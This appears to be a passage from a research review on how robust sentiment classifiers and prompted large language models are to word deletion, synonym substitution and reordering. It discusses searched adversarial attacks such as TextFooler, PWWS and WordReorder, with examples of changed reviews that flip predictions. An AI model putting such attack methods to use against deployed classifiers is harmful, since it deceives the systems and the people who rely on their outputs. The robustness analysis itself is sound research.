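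The losses are also suspiciously large. Even if every 18-word sentence depended on a single word, and a two-label classifier guessed whenever that word was missing, deleting one word at random would lower accuracy by only about 3 points. XLNet lost 18.4 points on texts that people had approved. BERT lost 24.7 points to synonyms, more than the 17.7 it lost when Jin and colleagues replaced about a sixth of the words at random positions.

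Perhaps "one change" sometimes meant more than one word. The paper's example of synonym replacement changes two words, turning "precious stone" into "valued rock". Yet extra changes added surprisingly little loss. Averaged over all seven kinds of word change, BERT lost 11.0 points on the sentiment task with one change per text and 16.7 with up to four, so the first change did about twice as much damage as the rest combined. This could be because some sentences are much easier to flip than others, but that does not explain why the loss from the first change is so high.

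These problems make Moradi and Samwald's results weak evidence of how much each change reduces a sentiment classifier's performance. The ranking could still be right if all the losses were inflated equally, but the paper doesn't show that they were.

### How many changed texts still made sense

Moradi and Samwald also asked 20 people to judge altered texts from all five tasks, shown alongside the originals. Each person read 20 texts altered by deletion, synonyms, reordering or negation, which inserts or removes a "not". On average, the readers judged that 39% still made sense and fitted the original label, 12% made sense but needed a new label, and 49% no longer made sense. For milder changes, such as typos, repeated words and wrong verb endings, 94% of texts were understandable and kept their meaning.

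The 39% is worrying for anyone who scores altered texts by their old labels, but it combines four very different changes. Negation is meant to reverse a sentence's meaning, so it may well account for much of the 12%. The combined figures also can't show whether reordering or deletion produced more nonsense.

They do suggest that the annotators were lenient. On the sentiment texts, with up to one, two or three changes, the annotators kept an average of about 70% of the deletions, 81% of the synonym changes and 64% of the negations. At those rates, 54% of the texts in the user study would be usable even if every reordered text was nonsense, assuming the study contained equal numbers of all four changes. The participants accepted only 51% (39% plus 12%). A second reader would probably have rejected some of the 200 "usable" texts behind each accuracy figure, so some of the classifiers' errors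 on them were probably not errors.

### The ranking can depend on the dataset

A third experiment supports Zhao and Ma on long reviews and contradicts them on short texts. In *SenTest*, Chavan, Patankar and colleagues (2023) tested classifiers built on MPNet and DistilRoBERTa, two pretrained transformers further trained to turn a whole sentence into a single embedding. They compared shuffling all the words, after removing punctuation and capital letters, with replacing 20% of the words, chosen from the adjectives and adverbs, with synonyms. Their datasets included IMDB and a set of tweets that averaged 19 words and were labelled with emotions such as joy, anger and fear.

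| Classifier and dataset | Unaltered | Synonyms | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet, IMDB | 93.8% | 93.2% | 85.5% |
| DistilRoBERTa, IMDB | 92.0% | 91.3% | 83.8% |
| MPNet, tweets | 93.3% | 78.7% | 81.8% |
| DistilRoBERTa, tweets | 92.7% | 76.7% | 80.9% |

On IMDB, shuffling words lowered scores by more than 8 points, and substituting synonyms lowered them by less than 1. On the tweets, synonym substitution lowered scores by about 15 points and shuffling by about 12, even though the classifiers and the method of making the changes were the same.

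Chavan and colleagues don't explain the result for the tweets, though they suspect that their program often picked replacements by embedding, without regard to context. In a tweet, the one adjective it replaced may have been the only word that named the emotion, while a review of 235 words usually contains many other clues. Finer labels would make this problem worse, because a loose synonym can turn anger into sadness without turning a negative text into a positive one. Similar words did little harm in the SST-5 sentences, which are about as short as the tweets, but Zhao and Ma replaced words of every kind and so replaced important ones less often.

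### Searched attacks

The rankings change again when an attacker keeps altering a text until the classifier's answer flips. While developing a defence, Zhang and colleagues ran five attacks on ordinary LSTM and BERT classifiers. A sentence encoder had to rate each altered text as similar to the original. The table gives the share of attacks that failed, so a low figure means a vulnerable classifier. The last two columns give the share of successful attacks in which ChatGPT judged the altered text similar in meaning to the original.

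| Attack | LSTM, Amazon | BERT, Amazon | LSTM, IMDB | BERT, IMDB | Judged similar, Amazon | Judged similar, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (synonym substitution) | 0.1% | 15.4% | 0.0% | 21.8% | 78% | 85% |
| WordReorder (reordering) | 54.2% | 5.3% | 40.2% | 7.5% | 53% | 60% |
| Input reduction (deletion) | 30.9% | 41.7% | 30.7% | 36.0% | 78% | 73% |
| SynonymInsert (insertion) | 61.3% | 66.4% | 58.1% | 57.0% | 89% | 85% |
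| BAE-Insert (insertion) | – | 9.3% | – | 18.7% | 88% | 71% |

Reordering was the most effective attack on BERT but the least effective of the three main changes on the LSTM. Substitution almost always succeeded against the LSTM. The LSTM behaved as a classifier would if it relied mostly on individual words. But Moradi and Samwald found that ELMo, which is built from LSTMs, was more sensitive to reordering than the transformers, so the pattern may be specific to these classifiers.

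WordReorder comes from Moradi and Samwald's test, in which one rearrangement lowered BERT's sentiment accuracy by 15.8 points. In this comparison, it made BERT misclassify reviews in more than 92% of attempts. Such a high rate is hard to explain unless the attack tried many orders for each review. If it did, BERT's resistance to a typical shuffle gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying new orders.

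ChatGPT's judgements weaken that conclusion somewhat. It judged the reordered texts similar to the originals least often, and the sentence encoder also gave them the lowest average similarity on both datasets (0.79 on Amazon and 0.90 on IMDB). Multiplying each attack's success rate by the share of texts judged similar gives a rough estimate of how often it changed BERT's prediction while keeping the text similar to the original. The estimate is about 66% for substitution with TextFooler on both datasets, 50% on Amazon and 55% on IMDB for reordering, and 45% and 47% for deletion. By this estimate, substitution is the most effective of the three attacks against BERT, as it is against the LSTM.

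The estimate is approximate because ChatGPT's figures are not broken down by classifier. Zhang and colleagues call the share of texts that ChatGPT judged similar the "deception rate", but ChatGPT may be right when it answers "yes". A human reader asked to judge only the sentiment, not the meaning, might accept more of the reordered texts, which would move reordering back up the ranking.

The deletion attack, input reduction, had its own disadvantage because it removes the least salient words. The table therefore compares three particular programs, and a different deletion attack could have changed the ranking.

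### What a fair comparison would hold constant

A fair comparison would vary only the kind of change. Researchers would test the same fine-tuned classifier on the same texts, with the same labels, under all three changes. They would also select the words to change in the same way each time, either at random or by a search with a fixed number of queries.

One way to change the same number of words in each test is to pick a set of positions in each text and apply all three operations to them separately. The tester replaces the words there with synonyms, deletes them, or rearranges them among themselves. For example, the chosen words might be "good" and "bad" in "The acting is good, not bad". Substitution might give "The acting is decent, not awful", which is still positive. Deletion gives "The acting is, not", which expresses no sentiment, and rearrangement gives "The acting is bad, not good",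 which is negative.

Matching the number of words is therefore not enough. People would also have to label every altered text without seeing the original, with "cannot tell" among the options. The researchers could then report how often each operation changes or destroys the correct label, and how often the classifier errs on the texts that still have one. They would also need more than 200 texts. With 600 texts for each operation and accuracies around 75%, a 5-point difference would be about twice its standard error. Moradi and Samwald's annotators needed about a minute per text, so one person could check all 1,800 texts in 30 hours.

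*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) meets some of these conditions. It uses a single strength setting to control six kinds of change, including synonym substitution from WordNet. But it applies them to ordinary prose from the WikiText-2 dataset and has no sentiment task.

Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, tested a DistilBERT classifier trained on SST-2 with about 200 film-review sentences. They tested synonyms and reordering, but not deletion. The classifier's answer stayed the same for 100% of the texts with synonyms and 96.5% of the reordered ones. Both kinds of change were gentle, since the synonyms came from a prepared list and the reordering only swapped the first two words in both printed examples of a changed answer. In one of those examples, the classifier had labelled a sentence criticizing a film's "distended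 pace and foot-dragging rhythms" as positive. The swap changed the answer to negative, which is correct, but this counted as a failure in the test.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came closest to a matched design in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*. They took 200 texts from each of three datasets, including SST-2 and IMDB, and applied WordNet synonyms, random deletion and local shuffling to 5%, 10% and 20% of the words. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and four large language models on the same altered texts. They measured how often the most important word in a text was different after the change, rather than the classifiers' accuracy. They identified that word by deleting one word at a time. For BERT and RoBERTa together, the most important word was different in 83.4% of cases after deletion, 69.2% after shuffling and about 3% after synonym substitution.

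That order resembles Zhao and Ma's, but the measure may favour substitution. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' formula compares the positions of the top words, and deletion and shuffling move words to new positions even when the same word stays on top. The 3% for synonyms is also puzzlingly low, because the program was supposed to replace about 12% of the words on average and should have replaced the top word more often than that. Either the comparison was by position or the program made fewer replacements than planned. The lowest setting, 5%, also has no effect on many short texts, because the number of words to change is rounded down, which gives zero for an 18-word sentence.

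As a check, they repeated the analysis on only the texts whose predicted label had stayed the same. They must therefore have recorded every label before and after each change, so their data should already contain the missing comparison of how often each operation changes a classifier's answer.

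## Why pretrained transformers withstand some changes and fail on others

Shuffling the words of a review usually doesn't change the label a pretrained transformer gives it, but replacing a few well-chosen words often does. The explanation for the shuffling result is fairly well supported. These networks receive word order as an extra signal, and they can learn to predict most sentiment labels without using it. The usual explanations for how they handle deletion and substitution are less secure because they rest mainly on correlations.

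### Attention without position information

On its own, attention takes no account of word order. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, gives a short proof. Let X be a table with one word's embedding in each row. Attention multiplies X by three learned matrices to produce Q = XW_Q, K = XW_K and V = XW_V, and then computes

Attn(X) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V,

where ᵀ means exchanging rows and columns, and d is the length of an embedding. The product QKᵀ contains a relevance score for every pair of words. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and multiplying by V mixes the words in those proportions.

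Reordering the words means multiplying X by a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying by Pᵀ puts the words back, so PᵀP cancels out. The reordered text gives PQ, PK and PV instead of Q, K and V, and therefore

Attn(PX) = softmax(PQKᵀPᵀ/√d)PV

= P softmax(QKᵀ/√d)PᵀPV

= P Attn(X).

The second line holds because softmax works on each row separately, so reordering the rows and columns before softmax gives the same result as reordering them afterward. The outputs are the original outputs in the new order. A classifier that averages them therefore gets the same average and gives the same answer.

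Suppose that in "good, not bad" the new embedding for "good" is 50% "good", 20% "not" and 30% "bad". In "bad, not good" the mixture is the same, because the weights depend only on which words are present. Such a network could still learn that "not" and "bad" together mean something different from "bad" alone, which the simplest bag-of-words model can't do. But it couldn't tell whether "not" belongs to "good" or to "bad".

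Without positional encodings, adding layers doesn't make a transformer sensitive to word order. Cirrincione (2026), in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*, extends the proof to multiple layers by induction, since each layer passes the same vectors to the next, only in the new order. BERT normally classifies a text from the output for a special marker at the start instead of an average, but reordering the other words would leave that output unchanged too.

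The proof covers networks in which every word can attend to every other, such as BERT and RoBERTa. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) shows that the proof fails when each word can attend only to earlier ones, as in GPT-2. According to *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025), this is why such networks can work without any position information.

### Adding positions

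BERT and RoBERTa learn an embedding for each position and add it to the embedding of the word at that position. If R is the table of position embeddings, the original text enters the network as X + R and the reordered text as PX + R, because reordering moves the words but not the position embeddings. The proof requires the reordered input to be P(X + R), or PX + PR, so it fails whenever a word moves to a position with a different embedding.

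The effect is visible in the relevance score of word j for word i. Leaving out the scaling, Cirrincione's formula expands to

xᵢMxⱼᵀ + xᵢMpⱼᵀ + pᵢMxⱼᵀ + pᵢMpⱼᵀ,

where x stands for a word's embedding, p for a position's, and M for W_QW_Kᵀ. The first term depends only on the words. The last depends only on the positions, and could make every word attend strongly to the one before it, for example. The two in the middle combine words with positions. The last three terms allow the network to use word order, but training determines how much it does.

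*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) compares small transformers trained with different position encodings but otherwise identical. The data were random sequences of two symbols, whose order doesn't affect the correct prediction. Without position information, reordering a sequence changed the output by no more than rounding error (a variance of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶). With any of four kinds of position encoding, the variance was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶, which is far larger but still tiny, so the networks seem to have learned to ignore order almost completely when it didn't help them. The sequences weren't text, but word order may likewise be of little help to a sentiment classifier for much of its training.

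### Why sentiment training may leave order unused

During fine-tuning, the loss for a sentence is −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives the correct label. The gradient on that label's score is proportional in size to 1 − p, so if the words alone bring p to 0.99, the gradient is a fiftieth of its size at p = 0.5. Once a classifier has learned that "thrilling" is positive, further training therefore does very little to teach it the word's position.

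Using word order helps the network only on sentences whose sentiment is unclear from the words alone. SST-2 seems to have few such sentences, since BERT scored only about 6 points lower without word order in Hessel and Schofield's experiment.

The best evidence that the task is responsible is still Pham and colleagues' finding that networks fine-tuned to judge grammar are highly sensitive to word order. BERT's internal representations also respond to order. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) compares the vectors BERT uses to summarize a text before and after shuffling. Their cosine similarity was 0.890 when blocks of eight words changed places and 0.724 when single words did. RoBERTa's summary vectors changed less, though according to the paper this depends on the method used to combine the word vectors.

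Fine-tuning on sentiment seems to leave BERT's position embeddings mostly unchanged. Cirrincione fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 for three passes through the data and tracked the distance between the two closest position embeddings. The distance stayed at about 0.35, varying by less than 1%. This is weak evidence, since the other distances could have changed, and the network could learn to use the same embeddings differently.

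In *On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility*, Tatariya, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2025) showed how much the value of position information varies between tasks. They pretrained three RoBERTa networks in each of seven languages: one without position information, one with absolute positions (first word, second word and so on), and one with relative positions, which encode the distance between two words. In English, the network without positions scored 0.80 out of 1 on classifying texts by topic, compared with 0.83 for absolute and 0.82 for relative positions. On parsing (working out the grammatical links between words), it scored 13.87 out of 100, compared with 78.84 for absolute and 86.61 for relative positions.

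This comparison isolates position information well because the researchers kept the other settings the same, but they caution that those settings may have suited the networks with positions better. The topic test also had only 99 texts per language, and in Italian the network without positions fell much further behind, scoring 0.74 compared with 0.86 and 0.85. Topic is also probably easier than sentiment to classify from single words, since negating a sentence rarely changes its topic.

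Word order also matters less when a model can infer it from the words. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* reports that shuffling lowered scores on nearly all GLUE tasks, but that the loss was small or absent when a pretrained language model first guessed the original order. The shuffled words are all that this model sees of the text, so much of the damage from shuffling must come from the text's unfamiliar form.

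### Two labels and five

If fine-tuning teaches a classifier to use word order only where the labels require it, finer labels might make it more sensitive to order. Moving "very" turns "The plot is dull, the acting very good" into "The plot is very dull, the acting good". This could change a five-class label by one step, while with two classes, many readers would hesitate to call either version positive or negative.

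The number of labels may explain little of the difference between the SST-2 and SST-5 results. Shuffling flipped 16% of the correct SST-2 answers in *Out of Order*, while XLNet lost about 24% of its SST-5 accuracy. But a classifier guesses correctly more often with two labels than with five, and if we count only accuracy above the level of guessing, the losses are 32% and 38%. The networks and the selection of sentences also differed, which could account for much of the remaining gap.

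The idea is therefore only a hypothesis. A direct test would be to fine-tune one pretrained network twice on the same non-neutral SST sentences, once with each set of labels, and evaluate both versions on the same shuffled test sentences.

### Pretraining on shuffled text

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, tested how much pretraining depends on word order. They pretrained RoBERTa on books and English Wikipedia after shuffling every sentence so that no word stayed in its place. In other versions, they kept runs of two, three or four words together. They then fine-tuned the models on sentences in normal order.

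The table shows accuracy on SST-2 and on PAWS, where the network decides whether two sentences with mostly the same words mean the same thing. The last three rows are controls.

| Pretraining | SST-2 | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 93.75% | 94.49% |
| Shuffled, keeping runs of four words | 92.46% | 94.26% |
| Shuffled, keeping runs of two words | 91.78% | 93.53% |
| Shuffled word by word | 90.41% | 89.69% |
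| Ordinary text, without position embeddings | 83.21% | 57.22% |
| Words drawn at random according to their frequency | 83.17% | 58.59% |
| None | 82.0% | 56.62% |

Ordinary pretraining improved SST-2 accuracy by 11.75 points, while pretraining on fully shuffled sentences improved it by 8.41, about 72% as much. Sinha and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps mainly by teaching a network which words tend to occur together. Pretraining on random words, which lack these patterns, hardly helped.

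Pretraining on shuffled text made the networks worse at grammar. When they had to choose between a correct and an incorrect verb form without fine-tuning, their accuracy was 91.17% after ordinary pretraining and 58.96% after pretraining on text shuffled word by word, where guessing would give 50%. Shuffled pretraining lowered SST-2 accuracy by only 3.34 points.

The experiment isolates the effect of word order in pretraining, since the architecture, the words and the amount of training were the same. But the test sentences were in normal order, so these scores don't directly explain why a trained classifier withstands shuffling.

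Sinha and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on shuffled sentences and tested them on normal ones. Accuracy on SST-2 stayed above 80% but was noticeably lower than after normal fine-tuning, even for the networks pretrained on shuffled text. The researchers infer that those networks must learn to use word order to some extent during normal fine-tuning. Sentiment training therefore encourages some use of word order, even if only weakly.

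### The order that shuffling left behind

The network pretrained on shuffled text beat the one without position embeddings by 7.2 points on SST-2. If shuffling had removed all information about order, the position embeddings should not have helped.

Position information could have helped the network work out which words belonged to the same sentence, since RoBERTa processes several sentences together in pretraining. Sinha and colleagues tested this by training a network on text with words shuffled across the whole stretch. It did worse than the network trained on words shuffled only within each sentence, but still much better than the one without position information, so sentence boundaries can't be the whole explanation.

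Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) found in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* that some order had survived the shuffling. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled the text before RoBERTa's tokenizer split rarer words into pieces. A word such as "underwhelming" might become "under", "whelm" and "ing", and these pieces would stay together in the right order wherever the word landed. The network could learn from them that neighbouring positions are related.

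Some neighbouring words also stay together by chance, especially in short sentences. In a random shuffle of n words, each pair of neighbours has a 1/n chance of staying side by side in the same order. That chance is 20% in a five-word sentence and less than 6% in an 18-word one.

Sentence length provides a subtler clue. Some words, such as "thank" in "thank you", occur more often in short sentences, so knowing a word helps predict how far away the end of the sentence is. Ravishankar and colleagues tested this by pretraining two small networks on artificial sentences of randomly drawn words. The position embeddings showed a pattern when short and long sentences used different word distributions, but not when all the words came from one distribution.

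A further experiment tested whether the original, full-size networks retained information about word order. A simple classifier received the final representations of two words from a normal sentence and predicted which word came first. With 10,000 training examples, it was right 80.4% of the time for ordinary pretraining, 71.8% for shuffled pretraining and 50.2% without position embeddings. This shows that position information survives to the network's last layer. It is weaker evidence that the network has learned the normal order of English words, because the network received each word's position as input.

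The correction shows that some order information survived in shuffled pretraining, but it doesn't overturn the main result for sentiment. The small networks isolate the effect of sentence length on position embeddings. Ravishankar and colleagues didn't fine-tune them for any task, so they can't be used to determine how much the surviving order information contributed to the 90.41% on SST-2.

Tests on other tasks support the view that sentiment classification depends unusually little on word order. Pretraining on text with shuffled words lowered scores on six harder tasks by an average of 8.1 points, compared with 3.3 on the GLUE tasks. In one of the six, WinoGrande, the model must choose which of two people or things a word refers to. Accuracy there fell from 62.9% to 55.7%, not far above guessing.

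They also added position embeddings to the network that had none, just before fine-tuning, but SST-2 accuracy didn't improve. Apparently, fine-tuning on sentiment can adjust a network that already uses positions but can't teach one to use them from scratch, either because the task depends too little on word order or because it has too few examples.

Researchers haven't settled how much each cause contributes. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) lists three possible reasons why shuffling words has little effect: the tasks don't need word order, the networks don't rely on it, or the shuffling leaves enough of it intact. The paper describes these hypotheses as not yet widely validated.

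### XLNet's permutation objective

XLNet's pretraining has the network predict the words of a sentence in a random order, but every word keeps its original position. For "The acting is good", it might first predict "good" from "acting" and then "The" from both, with "acting" still marked as the second word and "good" as the fourth. So although the pretraining objective has "permutation" in its name, it gives the network no practice on reordered text. If anything, it should teach the network to rely on positions, because the network needs to know which position it is predicting.

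XLNet lost the fewest points to reordering in Moradi and Samwald's comparison, but the comparison doesn't show why. XLNet uses relative positions, while BERT and RoBERTa use absolute ones, and its training data differ from BERT's. Either difference could have helped. There are also doubts about the figures themselves.

StructBERT's pretraining includes a task with reordered text. The model handled Lu and Datta's misplaced "not" phrases perfectly, but so did RoBERTa, whose pretraining has no such task. The task therefore isn't necessary for passing their test, though it may still help. To isolate its effect, researchers would have to pretrain two networks that differ only in their objectives, then test both on shuffled reviews. Sinha and colleagues used a similar approach to compare the effects of different word orders in pretraining.

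### Hidden words and deleted words

Learning to predict hidden words doesn't necessarily prepare BERT for deleted ones. In pretraining, BERT has to predict about 15% of the tokens, and a placeholder usually marks where each one stood. Deletion leaves no placeholder and moves every later word to an earlier position. Predicting a word that fits the sentence also may not restore the original sentiment, since both "good" and "bad" fit in "The acting is ___".

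The available comparison gives little support to the theory that training a model to fill in placeholders for hidden words helps it withstand deletion. In Moradi and Samwald's experiment, deletion did about as much damage to BERT, which trains this way, as to XLNet, which doesn't. ELMo, which predicts words from left to right and from right to left, lost less than either. These networks differ in too many ways to rule out a benefit from this training, but BERT didn't show the advantage the theory predicts.

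Position encoding may matter more. Deleting the first word of a review changes the absolute position of every other word but none of the distances between them. Deleting a word in the middle changes the distances only between words on opposite sides of the gap. A network with relative positions might therefore cope better with deletions. Tatariya and colleagues trained networks that could test this, with one absolute-position and one relative-position version for each language, but the published comparison uses texts without deletions.

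A simple way to separate the effect of losing words from the effect of closing the gaps they leave would be to delete the same words with and without placeholders. If BERT did much better with placeholders, closing the gaps would explain the difference. Repeating the test on the shuffled and control networks that Sinha and colleagues released could then show whether the benefit of placeholders depends on what the network learned in pretraining.

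### Rare replacement words

Researchers usually explain the success of synonym attacks by the rare words they introduce. A classifier has seen few examples of these words, so it may have learned poor embeddings for them or associated them with the wrong label. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) found that replacement words were rarer than the originals in all four attacks they studied. One successful attack changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy". RoBERTa's prediction changed from positive, with 99.9% confidence, to negative, with 56.3% confidence.

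The table shows how the attacks affected RoBERTa on IMDB, where its original accuracy was 93.4%. The frequencies are averages of the natural logarithm of word counts in the training data, so a difference of 1 means one word is about 2.7 times as common as the other. The "random" and "prioritized" attacks both replace randomly selected words with WordNet synonyms. The random attack picks any synonym, while the prioritized attack picks the one that changes the classifier's confidence most.

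| Attack | Original words | Replacements | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6 | 3.4 | 87.3% |
| Prioritized | 7.6 | 3.6 | 41.5% |
| GeneticAttack | 6.5 | 3.7 | 47.7% |
| PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 41.0% |

In the first two rows, the original words are equally common and the replacements almost equally rare, yet accuracy differs by 46 points. Rarity alone therefore can't explain the damage. The choice of synonym matters far more. PWWS used noticeably more common words than the prioritized attack but did as much harm. Similarly, on SST-2, both kinds of replacement averaged 2.1, but accuracy was 87.2% after the random attack and 68.9% after the prioritized one.

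Rare words could still make an attack easier by giving the attacker more words that the classifier handles badly. Mozes and colleagues found some support for this when they replaced the rare words in attacked texts with more common words of similar meaning. RoBERTa's accuracy on the IMDB texts altered by PWWS rose from 41.0% to 75.4%. But undoing replacements chosen to fool the classifier should help even if their frequency is irrelevant. An existing method that detects and repairs altered words without using frequency raised accuracy to 68.7%.

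When the attacks could use only replacements as common as the original words, they were much less effective. They also had fewer candidates to choose from, so either the frequency of the words or the number of candidates could explain the difference. A cleaner experiment would give two attacks the same number of candidates per word, but limit one to common words and the other to rare ones. People would need to check that both sets of candidates preserve the sentiment, because rare synonyms often have the wrong sense. "Odoriferous", for example, is rare, but it would not work as praise for a romantic comedy.

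## Large language models asked to judge sentiment

A fine-tuned classifier receives only the review and can answer only with the labels it learned in training. A prompted large language model, such as ChatGPT, receives the review with an instruction, for example to say whether the review is positive or negative. It needs no training on labelled reviews, but the prompt may contain a few labelled examples (few-shot) or none (zero-shot). The tester either reads the label from the text the model writes or checks whether "positive" or "negative" has the higher probability as the next word. Some newer models write out their reasoning before they answer.

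An experimenter can change either the review or the instruction. *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (2025) changes the instruction, replacing "a sentiment classification agent" with "a classification agent" or "a sentiment analysis agent". *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) cites earlier research in which rewording the instruction changed which model ranked higher. Changes to the instruction test how carefully a developer has to write the prompt, so only changes to the review are comparable with the tests on BERT.

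### ChatGPT in 2023

In an early test of this kind, *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance*, Ouyang, MaungMaung and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to label each text positive, negative or neutral in a single word. They used 983 Amazon reviews, averaging about 50 words, and 1,101 SST sentences, averaging about 19. They changed at most one word per text, either by adding a typo or by using PWWS to replace a word with a WordNet synonym.

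| ChatGPT's accuracy | Amazon | SST |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89.4% | 80.7% |
| One typo | 76.4% | 61.3% |
| One synonym | 57.8% | 38.7% |

The reported success rate of the synonym attack on ChatGPT was 36% on Amazon and 52% on SST. The 52% is a share of the texts ChatGPT classified correctly before the attack. The reported 19% for typos on SST is a share of all the texts, and it rises to 24% when counted only among those ChatGPT first got right.

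Only the one-word limit protected the meaning of the texts, and the paper reports no human check of the altered versions. In the printed example, "a fabric of complex ideas" became "a cloth of complex ideas", and ChatGPT's answer changed from positive to neutral. The new sentence is clumsy but still praises the film, so the neutral answer looks like a real error. It is unknown how many of the other changed answers were real errors.

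The SST figures probably rest on very few sentences. An accuracy of 38.71% isn't possible with 1,101 texts, since 426 correct answers would give 38.69% and 427 would give 38.78%. All the SST accuracies are possible with 31 sentences. If Ouyang and colleagues used only 31, the 52% attack success rate means 13 successes in 25 attempts, and the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to 70%.

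PWWS also needs the classifier's probabilities to choose its words, but the prompt asked ChatGPT for only a one-word answer, and the paper doesn't explain where the probabilities came from. If they came from another classifier, a search aimed at ChatGPT itself might have lowered its accuracy further.

Some of the changed answers could be random. Ouyang and colleagues note that ChatGPT can answer the same question differently even when its randomness setting is zero, but they don't report how often this happened with unaltered reviews. It was probably rare, because replacing a word with one that sounds the same, such as "or" with "ore", lowered accuracy on Amazon reviews by only 5 points, compared with 32 for synonyms.

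ChatGPT's results also depended on its version and the prompt. With the same Amazon data and settings, it was worse at recognizing neutral reviews in December 2023 than in June. Adding one example of each label to the prompt slightly lowered accuracy, while adding a single neutral or negative example seemed to raise it. The Amazon set was a poor test of such differences because 89.9% of its reviews were positive. A program that always answered "positive" would have been slightly more accurate than ChatGPT.

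One-word changes reversed about half of ChatGPT's correct answers on SST, so it is hard to accept Ouyang and colleagues' conclusion that the system is robust, if somewhat weaker against synonyms. The result suggests that ChatGPT was vulnerable in 2023, but the exact percentages should not be given much weight.

### Reading scrambled text

Large language models can be very good at repairing scrambled text, but the best-known result concerns scrambled letters, so it doesn't show that they cope with reordered words. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled the letters inside each word and left the words in order, so that "Jon Rahm won" became "oJn amRh wno". They asked GPT-4 to restore 418 sentences from news stories published between March and August 2023, recent enough that it was unlikely to have memorized them.

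One study measured how well models restored scrambled sentences using edit distance, the number of single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. If a scrambled sentence is 100 edits from the original and the model's version is 5 edits away, the recovery rate is 95%. GPT-4's recovery rate was above 95% even when every letter could move.

In a separate test, GPT-4 answered 346 questions using scrambled news text as evidence. Cao and colleagues scored this as

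(accuracy with scrambled text − accuracy with random letters) / (accuracy with normal text − accuracy with random letters),

which is 100% if scrambling does no harm and 0% if the scrambled text is no more useful than random letters. GPT-4 scored 87.8%. The two percentages are on different scales, so the difference between them has no direct meaning, but the second test shows that near-perfect repair doesn't guarantee equally good answers. Neither test involved sentiment.

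The letters of a scrambled word narrow down the original much more than the words of a scrambled sentence do. Few English words use the letters of "thrilling", but the words of "The acting is good, not bad" can also form "The acting is bad, not good", which reverses the verdict. *Word Form Matters* (2025) finds that language models reconstruct scrambled words mainly from the form of the word, with little help from context. That ability would not help them restore word order or guess a deleted word.

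Models do much worse when they have to restore the order of larger units. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) tests this with scrambled expressions. Of the expressions a model could explain well when intact, it restored 40.2% when two neighbouring pairs of parts had stayed together, but only 18.4% when no neighbouring parts had.

A large language model doesn't have to recover the original sentence to classify its sentiment, since one word such as "thrilling" may be enough. If the words of "good, not bad" are shuffled, a model could rearrange them into "bad, not good", which is fluent but has the opposite sentiment. A useful experiment would be to ask a model for both the restored sentence and the sentiment label, then count how often only the sentence is right and how often only the label is.

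### Word replacement in newer models

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on SST-2 sentences with small changes made by GPT-4o, using about 100 sentences for most kinds of change. Up to four annotators first checked whether each new sentence was fluent and had the intended change. Other annotators then labelled its sentiment without seeing the original label, and the researchers discarded sentences judged neutral. If the sentiment had changed, the researchers updated the label, so the correct answer changed too.

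Their score is the percentage of sentences on which a model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. It is therefore not an attack success rate, and a model can have a high score without losing any accuracy. BERT, in the first column, was fine-tuned on SST-2, and the other models received a prompt.

| Change | BERT | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
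| Replacing words | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Using old-fashioned words | 5.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Swapping two people or things | 4.5 | 4.5 | 7.6 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Shortening or lengthening | 3.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Adding an evaluative phrase | 19.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| Adding a negation | 22.9 | 16.7 | 17.7 | 15.6 | 16.7 | 17.7 |

The first row is the closest to synonym substitution, although it also includes broader or narrower terms, idioms and invented words. GPT-5's score of 1.0 means that one of the 100 sentences was affected. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.2 to 5.4 for GPT-5 and 2.8 to 12.5 for BERT, so the test is too small to show that GPT-5 handles replacements better. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 also ran at a setting that lets their answers vary, which could explain a changed answer or two.

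These scores can't be compared directly with ChatGPT's 52%, and they don't show that the problem has gone away. Otmakhova and colleagues didn't search for replacements that would fool the model, whereas PWWS does. Only 6% of BERT's results changed in their test, yet searched attacks reverse most of its correct answers. A low score in their test is therefore weak evidence of how GPT-5 would respond to a searched attack.

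Of these changes, only swapping two people or things, as in "Bob sued Bill" and "Bill sued Bob", is purely a reordering. It had little effect, like the noun swaps in *Out of Order*, and most of the large language models scored the same as BERT. The shortened sentences aren't a good test of deletion, because GPT-4o rewrote them to be fluent and a single score covers both shortened and lengthened sentences.

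Negation caused far more trouble. The annotators found that it changed the correct label of 53% of the sentences, so a model had to detect the negation and determine whether it changed the label. About one in six of each large language model's results changed. The score doesn't distinguish models that missed a reversal from those that detected one where there was none.

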